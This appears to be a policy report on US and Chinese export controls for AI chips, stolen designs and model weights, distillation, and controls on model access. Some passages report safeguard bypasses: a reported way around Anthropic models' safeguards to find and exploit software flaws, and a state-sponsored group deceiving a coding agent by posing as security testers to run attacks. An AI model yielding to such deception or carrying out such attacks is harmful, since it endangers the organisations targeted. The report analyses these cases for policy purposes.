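Data centres inside the United States are another gap. BIS's new rule applies when someone exports a chip or moves it within or between foreign countries, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese firm that rents chips in Texas. Nanos and colleagues say that Chinese companies may even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over remote access. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it had not become law by early December.

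### Did BIS estimate what the rule would achieve?

BIS says the rule is meant to "undermine" the ability of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models on rented American chips, which it says could lead to dangers such as better weapons and cyber-espionage. It calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls, because those companies already need a licence to receive the chips. This is a good argument that the old rules were inconsistent, but BIS does not estimate how much computing power the new rule will deny anyone. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) also noted the lack of figures.

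A short calculation would have shown which assumptions matter. Take the 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese organisations rented abroad, and suppose that 90 percent is in data centres above the threshold. BIS will review licence applications case by case, so suppose that it refuses half. If customers replace a quarter of what they lose by smuggling, buying Chinese chips or renting elsewhere, the rule denies them:

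1,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 340,000 H100-equivalents

That is 12 percent of the 2.8 million that Chinese organisations had access to. For a country whose computing power doubles every year, that is a delay of about two months. If BIS refuses every application, the share denied doubles to 24 percent and the delay grows to almost five months. The shares in this example are guesses, but they show that the licensing policy matters as much as the threshold, and BIS left that policy open.

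Early reactions suggest companies take the rule seriously. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have paused loans for related projects. Some of this business may return once BIS starts granting licences.

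Nvidia had already begun to limit the trade shortly before the rule, when, as Downing reported, it gave its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese business. Some of the decline would therefore have happened without the rule, and an assessor should subtract that part before crediting the rule.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train models inside China and run them on chips abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This fits the threshold, which restricts large linked clusters more than scattered small ones. Training in China would also raise demand for smuggled chips, because it takes the best chips a company can get. Forecasters should therefore estimate smuggling and renting together, since companies blocked from one may turn to the other.

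### Can BIS enforce it?

The new rule gives BIS much more to do. BIS has to process licences for five more countries, read reports from exporters and work out who is using computers in data centres across the world. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, about twice its 2024 budget. Avellar and Grunewald think that even this budget would still leave BIS with too few resources for the work. CNAS reported in 2025 that a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

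They therefore looked for checks that companies or outside auditors could carry out within about a year, and rated ten of them:

| Method | What it checks | Effectiveness | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Location | High | Established |
| Asking at short notice for random chips to be sent back | Location | High | New |
| Timing a chip's replies to known servers | Location | High | New |
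| Remote video inspections | Location | Medium | Fairly established |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Location | Medium | Fairly established |
| Tracing shipping documents | Location | Low | Fairly established |
| Stricter checks on customers | User | Medium | Established |
| Audits of those customer checks | User | Medium | Fairly established |
| Audits of what cloud companies supply | Use | Medium | New |
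| Comparing the stated use with the customer's business | Use | Low | Fairly established |

All the methods that Avellar and Grunewald rate highly check where a chip is. They rate the best method for checking how a chip is used only medium. In an illegal rental, every chip can be where its owner says it is, so BIS has better tools against smuggling than against illegal rentals.

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If a fraction s of the chips is missing and an inspector picks n at random from the list of serial numbers, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

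1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really had been missing, a check of ten chips chosen at random would have had a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Even if only 5 percent are missing, checking 59 gives a 95 percent chance. A small team could run such checks if it had a reliable list of the chips and could tell a real chip from a dummy. Asking for a chip back solves the problem of dummies, because a smuggler can't return a real chip that is in China.

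The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and has to go both ways, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. An answer from Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow answer is less informative, because a network fault can also cause a delay. The chip also has to prove its identity with a secret key, or a different chip could answer for it. Avellar and Grunewald add that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when many of them disappear.

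The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location, starting 180 days after enactment. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill, and members of the House introduced a companion bill the same month. No such requirement was in force in September 2026, when Avellar and Grunewald still classed delay-based checks as new to export enforcement. An assessor should assume the bill will have no effect in 2027 and only a partial effect after that, because millions of chips already in use might never get the feature.

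## Estimating theft of designs and copying of models

Theft can decide whether an export control works, because a company that has the files may no longer need the product. Someone stealing a chip design won't apply for an export licence, so the control only adds another offence to those that already cover theft. It also makes theft more tempting, because designs are more valuable when companies can't buy the product.

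What the files are worth depends on what else the recipient has.

| What a thief can take | What the recipient still needs | What it changes in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | A factory that can make the chip, memory to go with it, and software | C1, if a lack of good designs is holding back output |
| Manufacturing know-how | Suitable machines, materials and engineers who can adapt the recipe | C1, through the number of working chips |
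| Training methods | Chips, data and researchers | The computing power needed for a given capability |
| Model weights | Enough chips to run the model | The date the capability arrives |

Chip designs are probably worth the least to China now. Huawei can already design AI chips, but it lacks memory chips and a leading-edge factory. If it stole the plans for Nvidia's Rubin, it would have to rework them for SMIC's less advanced process, and the chip would be bigger and slower, with more defects.

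### Google's AI chip files

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, committed the best-documented theft of AI hardware secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

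In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties.

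On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, though Business Today (2026) reports the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing.

There is little sign that anyone in China gained from the files. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury his client "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did". The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A new start-up had no factory that could make Google's chips, and TSMC would have needed a US licence to make them for it.

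A larger company might have got more out of the software files. In the earlier illustration, Huawei's systems ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, and its 2026 chips did the work of 660,000 H100s. If stolen methods raised that share to 35 percent, the same chips would do the work of 770,000. An assessor should therefore ask who is likely to receive the files as well as who might take them.

### Know-how from Samsung, ASML and TSMC

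Factory secrets have more often reached companies that could use them. In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the alleged transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to CXMT. The prosecutors said a former Samsung researcher had copied out hundreds of production steps by hand, and CXMT had adapted the process to its own machines and begun mass production in 2023. In February 2025, a Seoul trial court had sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory technology to CXMT.

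CXMT matters because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If stolen know-how raised the share of layers that attach correctly from 98 to 99 percent, the share of eight-layer stacks that work would rise from 85 to 92 percent. On a base of 2 million working stacks a year, that would add about 170,000, enough for some 21,000 Ascend 910Cs. This gain is small compared with that from know-how that let CXMT start making HBM a year earlier.

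Another Chinese memory maker, Fujian Jinhua, could not make much memory without US toolmakers, whatever designs it had received. In 2018 US prosecutors accused it of conspiring with UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, to steal designs from the American company Micron. BIS put Jinhua on the Entity List that October, US toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua's new factory never reached large-scale production. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, while a US judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

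ASML's known losses mostly involve software and data, which are easier to steal than a machine. In 2019 a California court ordered XTAL, an already bankrupt company founded by former ASML employees, to pay $845 million for stealing software used in printing chip patterns. ASML later warned that a Chinese company associated with XTAL was marketing products that might infringe ASML's rights. In February 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken technical data. It did not expect the loss to materially harm its business, but it told the authorities that the theft might have broken export control rules.

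TSMC twice accused SMIC of taking its secrets. SMIC settled the first case in 2005 for $175 million. It settled the second in 2009 for $200 million and a block of shares, after a jury found against it. Yet SMIC stayed years behind TSMC. In 2017 it hired Liang Mong-song, who had led research at TSMC and then worked for Samsung, and two years later it began producing 14-nanometre chips. SMIC also had state money and imported machines, so Liang was not the only reason for its progress.

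Much of what an experienced engineer knows is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. A recipe may give the temperature for a step but not how to tell that a machine is drifting out of adjustment. Hiring engineers can therefore transfer more knowledge than theft. A team that included former ASML engineers reportedly built the prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, but even that team had not made a working chip with it by late 2025.

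### Theft of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets almost everything of value. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The thief therefore skips training, the stage that chip controls hinder most. Serving millions of people would still take many chips, so stolen weights would help a hacking team or a weapons laboratory more than they would help a whole AI industry.

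Stolen weights also go out of date. China's best open model is only about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, so stealing one of those closed models would gain a Chinese developer roughly three months, less the time needed to get it running. An unreleased model could be worth much more.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state or company stealing the weights of a leading closed model. This is weak reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. Weights have also leaked in simpler ways, as in 2023, when someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. Barnett points out that a developer that deleted every copy of a model might be unable to prove this to another government.

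Laboratories have improved their security, but probably not enough to stop a capable state. Anthropic adopted stricter protections in May 2025, but its policy did not require them to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Insiders are another risk. In October 2026 a former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room was in custody awaiting trial. Prosecutors said the engineer had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The accusation does not involve model weights, and no court has ruled on it.

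### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

A developer can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing any files. In distillation, the developer puts questions to a strong model, keeps the useful answers and trains another model on them. Chip controls don't prevent this, because the chips running the strong model stay in an American company's data centre and the developer receives only its answers.

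Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them, which gave 10,750 examples for further training of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. But distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the developer still needs chips to train and run the new model.

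Distillation is common worldwide and not in itself illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models, so much of the dispute is about broken contracts and false identities.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024 (NSA 2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies allegedly made millions of requests, spread across accounts and intermediaries to disguise them. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

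The advisory also disputes DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. It says the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker charge than government direction.

American laboratories have also published evidence of copying. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. Just Security reports that Google had seen similar attempts against its Gemini models, and that in 2024 Microsoft researchers had noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI. The laboratories can see the traffic,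 but they compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't easily check their figures.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting with US officials in Chengdu in July 2026. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. An embassy spokesman later called the advisory's allegations an attack on China's AI development. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US firms have also built products on Chinese open models. This is only loosely comparable to the alleged copying, because the Chinese developers published those models for others to use.

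### How much of the gap does distillation explain?

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up so much. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason".

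The number of requests doesn't show how much distillation helped these companies. The Shanghai researchers used only 5,000 answers, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have helped a lot, while many of MiniMax's 13 million may have added little. Distillation could also be central to these companies' strategy, as the advisory says, without being the main reason they caught up, because they might have made nearly as much progress with other data.

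A better test is whether Chinese models fall further behind after a laboratory cuts off the suspected accounts. If distillation is the main cause, the gap should widen over the next few releases, especially in the skills the developers were copying. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, predicted something like this when he argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves. If the gap hardly changes, the two people who disagreed with Washington are probably right.

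The evidence so far suggests that distillation helps substantially but is not a complete explanation. Nobody can distil a model before getting access to it, so a developer that relied on distillation alone would trail American releases and struggle to overtake them.

### Putting theft into the estimate

An assessor can treat theft as the chance that the target gets the capability without the controlled item during the control's useful life. Let p be the chance in any one year that someone steals the files and the recipient can use them. If there is a 40 percent chance that someone steals a model's weights and a 50 percent chance that the recipient can run it on a useful scale, p is 20 percent. Over T years, the chance of at least one useful theft is:

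1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

Suppose that the control would delay the target by D years if nobody stole anything, and that a useful theft would end the delay at once. The average delay is then:

[1 − (1 − p)ᴰ] / −ln(1 − p)

| Chance of useful theft each year | Chance within three years | Average delay if the control would otherwise gain three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 2.8 years |
| 20% | 49% | 2.2 years |
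| 50% | 88% | 1.3 years |

Theft shortens a brief delay much less than a long one. If the annual chance of theft, p, is 20 percent, a one-year delay shrinks only to about eleven months, because the thief has less time to succeed. This calculation assumes that p stays the same each year, but it would probably rise as the shortage got worse. Nobody has good data on p, so an assessor should try a range of values and ask the laboratory's security staff which ones they could defend.

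Stolen training methods and distillation usually shorten a delay without ending it. Let e be the factor by which they reduce the computing power the target needs. The formula for the delay in reaching a capability becomes:

delay = [ln(C0/C1) − ln(e)] / ln(g × a)

If the denial share is 75 percent, the target's computing power doubles each year, and the computing needed for the capability falls by two-thirds each year, the delay is about nine months. If copying also halved the computing needed, the delay would be less than five months.

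But an assessor should make this subtraction only for copying that the control causes. If a Chinese developer would have distilled American models anyway, then without the control it would have had both the copied skills and the extra chips, so e drops out of the comparison. Stolen weights are different because the target gets the finished model on the same day with or without the control.

A stolen method also loses its advantage as others find equally good ones. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A method that halves the computing power needed is therefore worth about seven and a half months of ordinary progress at the slowest rate and about two months at the fastest.

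### Security, prosecution and limits on accounts

Some of these risks are worth reducing. Large model weights are harder to steal because they take time to copy. A thief could copy a terabyte over a network in a little more than two hours at one gigabit a second, but would need 93 days if the computers holding the weights could send out only one megabit a second. A busy commercial service needs a higher limit than that, and a limit on network traffic won't stop someone who walks out with a drive. A government could require such protections before it relies on a chip control to keep a model's capabilities from a rival.

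Trade-secret prosecutions come too late to protect a product with a short life. Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, 22 months after the copying began, by which time much of what the files described may already have been ageing. His penalty was also modest. One of the Chinese start-ups had offered him about $14,800 a month, according to the indictment, so the restitution equalled roughly thirteen months of that pay. In another case, an Israeli citizen working in Arizona was sentenced to time served after admitting to a conspiracy to steal chip-design data, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

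Sanctions can reach recipients whom US prosecutors can't arrest. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the State Department used a law on trade-secret theft for the first time, against a Russian broker and two companies. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). Such penalties would hurt a large exporter far more than a start-up with no American customers or suppliers.

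AI companies can counter distillation by checking customers' identities, limiting how much each account uses and sharing warnings with one another. The September advisory also suggests subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. This could harm many ordinary customers. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other accounts. It would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 innocent customers. Companies would need much stronger evidence before deliberately giving anyone worse answers.

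### Hiring rules and deemed exports

Hiring rules deal with the knowledge that employees take with them when they leave. A company can pay key engineers to stay, or a government can review their moves abroad, as Taiwan does for travel to China. California, where many of the leading AI laboratories are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The movement of ideas between American firms has helped them stay ahead, and stricter rules would slow that movement too.

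The deemed-export rule applies before a foreign employee sees controlled technology. It doesn't cover permanent residents, and most research that a university intends to publish is exempt, so it mainly burdens private laboratories that employ people on temporary visas.

That burden could be heavy. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had first degrees from China, slightly more than had them from the United States. If a laboratory had 1,000 technical staff and 150 of them had to wait three months for a licence, it would lose up to 37 person-years of work, not counting the people who took jobs elsewhere to avoid the wait.

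The rule would also have missed some known risks. Ding joined Google in 2019, and prosecutors said the thefts began three years later, when a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. A check when he was hired would probably have found nothing. Refusing a licence can even send knowledge to the target country. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist. It let him leave for China five years later, and he went on to lead the Chinese missile programme.

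A narrower rule could apply only to people who can copy model weights or full production recipes, whatever their nationality, and require continuing checks on how they use that access. If 20 of the laboratory's 1,000 staff had such access and each waited three months for approval, the laboratory would lose five person-years of work.

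## Controls on AI software and model weights

A chip control can still work if some chips leak. If 2 percent of foreign customers pass their chips to a banned buyer, the buyer gets about 2 percent of the chips. But if 2 percent of the companies that hold an AI model's weights pass them on, the buyer gets the whole model and can copy it freely. The buyer still needs chips to run the copies, but the control on the weights has failed completely.

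An assessor therefore has to estimate how long the file will stay secret. Suppose n organisations hold it, and each has a chance q of losing it in any one year. If those risks are independent, the chance that nobody has lost it after T years is:

(1 − q)ⁿᵀ

If each holder of a file has a 2 percent annual risk of a leak, the chance that the file stays secret for a year is 94 percent with three holders, 36 percent with 50 and almost zero with 500.

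Most people who use a leading model never receive the file containing its weights. They send questions over the internet and get answers back. A government can therefore try to control the file, the use of the model or the knowledge needed to build it. Four measures since 2020 have differed in which of these they targeted.

| Measure | What needs a licence | What it leaves out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
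| US rule on satellite-image software, January 2020 | One type of program, for every country except Canada | Programs that lack any of four features | Expired in January 2023 |
| US entry 4E091, January 2025 | Weights of the largest closed models | Open weights, and closed models weaker than the best open one | Never enforced; removed in November 2026 |
| US letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Any foreign person's use of two models | At first, nothing | Ended on 30 June 2026 |
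| China's draft list, 16 October 2026 | 23 AI technologies | Public technology, and use through websites, apps and programming interfaces | Draft |

### The satellite-image software

The 2020 control covered programs that train a neural network to find objects in satellite and other geospatial images. According to BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), a program needed a licence only if it did all of the following:

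1. let the user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, through a graphical interface;
2. adjusted the examples to a common scale, colour and rotation;
3. trained a network to detect the object from them;
4. used the trained network to find the object in images by matching its rotational pattern.

This wording spared the rest of the AI industry but made the control easy to avoid. A developer could have replaced the graphical interface with typed commands and sold the program without a licence, and the buyer could have added an interface later. Replacing the interface would have taken a programmer a few days, whereas Nvidia had to design a new chip to get under the 2022 thresholds.

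BIS put the software in a temporary class, 0Y521, for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage but are not yet on the control list. Law360's *A Look at New Limits on Geospatial Imagery Software* describes this as a relatively quick holding measure, separate from BIS's wider study of emerging AI technologies. The classification lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice if the United States has proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the relevant international regime.

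The United States made its proposal within the first year, but the pandemic delayed its consideration. BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that Wassenaar did not formally meet in 2020 and that its limited discussions in 2021 left too little time for the proposal. Because members had only 2022 to consider it properly, the lapse is weaker evidence of allied opposition than it first appears.

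BIS could also have extended the control unilaterally after three years if its under secretary had found that this served national security or foreign policy, but it let the control lapse. Until then, American developers needed a licence to sell the program even to Britain or Japan, while their British and Japanese competitors faced no such requirement under Wassenaar's rules.

### Entry 4E091 and the training threshold

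Five years later BIS tried to control models themselves. Entry 4E091 covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) cited chemical and biological weapons, powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance as the reasons. The risk of evasion seemed even greater than with chips, because anyone with a copy of the weights can send it anywhere immediately.

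Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that BIS chose training operations as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed does about 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the amount BIS set, 10²⁶ operations, would take about 8,000 H100s a full year, or 32,000 of them three months.

But the proxy was already unreliable. By the same calculation, DeepSeek used about 4 percent of that amount to train the base model of r1, which came out the same month as the entry. The threshold would also have become outdated quickly. At the slowest rate of progress Barnett cites, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would have taken less than a seventh as many by November 2026. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the threshold over time, which would have exempted even more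 of these efficient models.

BIS handled open models more sensibly. The entry did not cover weights that a developer had published, or closed models less powerful than the best open one. This follows the principle in the supercomputer studies that a threshold should never fall below what the target can get anyway. The limit would have risen automatically with each better open model. Oddly, a developer might have needed a licence to send weights to one customer in Brazil but not to publish them worldwide.

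The entry in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reached well beyond American companies. It covered weights produced in foreign data centres that used controlled chips, including versions that someone had trained further. Gibson Dunn doubted that all foreign developers would learn of this claim of jurisdiction or accept it. BIS also has no practical way to detect a file moving between two foreign computers.

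The rule's security conditions were more practical. For approved data centres, BIS limited how fast information could leave any system with access to the weights. If someone could extract a model through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to narrow uses, such as querying the model. Conditions like these lower each holder's annual risk, q.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Commerce Department announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, and that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. Nobody enforced 4E091 before BIS removed it, so its record can't show whether it would have stopped anyone from obtaining a model.

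### The directive of 12 June 2026

The government's next attempt was a letter on 12 June 2026, in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable and Mythos, then its most advanced models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that another US company had reportedly warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. People who used it could get the models to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

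Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). If that was right, an attacker could have used a competitor's model, and a control on one company's models would have achieved very little. Some suspected the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February.

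The letter covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. An internet address roughly shows a user's location but not their nationality, and an American business customer may have Canadian staff. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

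On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5. Commerce ended the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

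The directive could therefore have delayed an attacker by 18 days at most, unless someone used that time to strengthen the safeguards or fix vulnerable software. For the first two weeks, it also kept both models from the people defending American power grids and hospitals.

### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown calls the directive unprecedented. BIS's old advice that rented computing is not an export also covered software used over a network, as long as the user received no source code or technology. The 2025 rule for approved data centres left people free to use models through a programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another. The pending Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power to control remote use, so members of Congress evidently thought it lacked that power.

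Treating the model itself as controlled "technology" is also difficult. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name an item for which the models were necessary.

Commerce has arguments for its position. It relied partly on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, in the same section of ECRA as the three-factor test. It also cited a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching foreign military intelligence. That risk is plausible for a model that writes working attack code, but the rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown also considers a narrower reading, in which BIS was worried about the dangerous output of these two models and was not claiming authority over AI models in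 general.

A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's legal authority. Such claims rarely succeed, and BIS's change of mind would probably not be enough for this one to win. The court may also find the case moot because the directive has ended. BIS then avoided the question of legal authority in its November rule on rented computing by attaching the licence to the movement of chips.

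### China's draft list

China's commerce ministry published a draft on 16 October 2026 that would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore keep selling access to a restricted model to customers in Brazil, as long as the weights stayed on its own servers. It would not have to work out each user's nationality, which was the problem that made the American directive fail.

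The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The Chinese controls might affect future open models differently from existing ones. AsiaOne reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that developers might need some form of approval before publishing a restricted model. The American entry did not restrict publication. If Beijing withheld approval for its best models, there would be fewer strong open models, and American controls on closed ones would stay effective longer. The ministry has given no sign that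 it intends this, and Chinese developers have gained many foreign users by publishing their weights.

### What a software entry has to get right

A control can work only if the software or weights are unpublished, because nobody can recall a published file. The methods for building them must also be unpublished. The satellite-image program may have been private, but textbooks covered the basic techniques for training networks to recognise objects, so a competent foreign team could have built something similar.

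It also needs few holders, as the formula above implies. Weights that stay in a developer's own data centres meet this condition much more easily than weights that the developer installs on customers' servers. China's draft sets its boundary in about the right place on this point.

A control should cover an item that no open model is about to match. If open models trail closed ones by three months, a rule with a four-month compliance period, like 4E091's, would take effect too late for any model already on sale. A standing entry covers new models from their first day, so it could gain the full three months for each one. In cybersecurity, where open models are further behind, the gain could be about twice as long.

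If the control covers use as well as files, the company must be able to tell users apart. How well it can do so determines how far the military use has to outweigh the civil one. Let s be the share of blocked users who would do serious harm. Blocking the whole group makes sense only if:

harm from one dangerous user ÷ benefit to one ordinary user > (1 − s) / s

If one in 100,000 blocked users is dangerous, blocking the group is worthwhile only if the harm that user would do is at least about 100,000 times the benefit each harmless user loses. If the company can narrow the group until one in 100 is dangerous, the harm needs to be only 99 times the benefit. Both figures double if half of the dangerous users can switch to an open model.

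These conditions leave few good candidates for control. The best is probably a set of unreleased weights, held by one or two laboratories, for a model with unusual hacking or weapons abilities. A general assistant with millions of customers might have weights worth protecting, but it is a poor candidate for a control on use, even if a few of those customers are spies.

### Do open models make control futile?

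Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that any control should be narrow. The small gap between China's best open model and the best closed models supports this argument.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 provides a more specific test, because British and American government testers examined its hacking ability six weeks after the directive. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

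| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Flaws in a browser component, out of 41, that the model exploited to run any code it chose | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 could sometimes break into a weakly defended network from start to finish, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A control on closed models can no longer keep that ability from anyone with the chips to run a very large open model.

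The last row supports the other side. The open model failed completely at writing code that takes over a well-defended program, which is close to the ability that reportedly led to the June directive. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have found those models less helpful. But this is the right comparison for someone who has stolen the weights or bypassed the safeguards, which is the case a control is meant for.

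People who favour broader control can also point to an attack that needed no stolen weights. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A control limited to weights, like 4E091, would not have covered this attack. A licence requirement for foreign users would formally have covered it, but the group had deceived the model by posing as security testers and could presumably have lied about its nationality too. Limits on use might also slow distillation, which would keep open models further behind.

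When broad controls suddenly cut off access to American models, they give US allies another reason to depend on Chinese developers. Chip controls mostly avoid this problem, but a foreign company that loses an American model can download a Chinese one the same day. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to keep open models as a hedge because Washington has shown that it can cut off access within days.

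The sceptics are right about general-purpose models, for which a control gains a few months at most and annoys many customers. The case for control is better for a narrow, dangerous skill in which open models are still well behind, provided that defenders use the extra time. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers get anything comparable.

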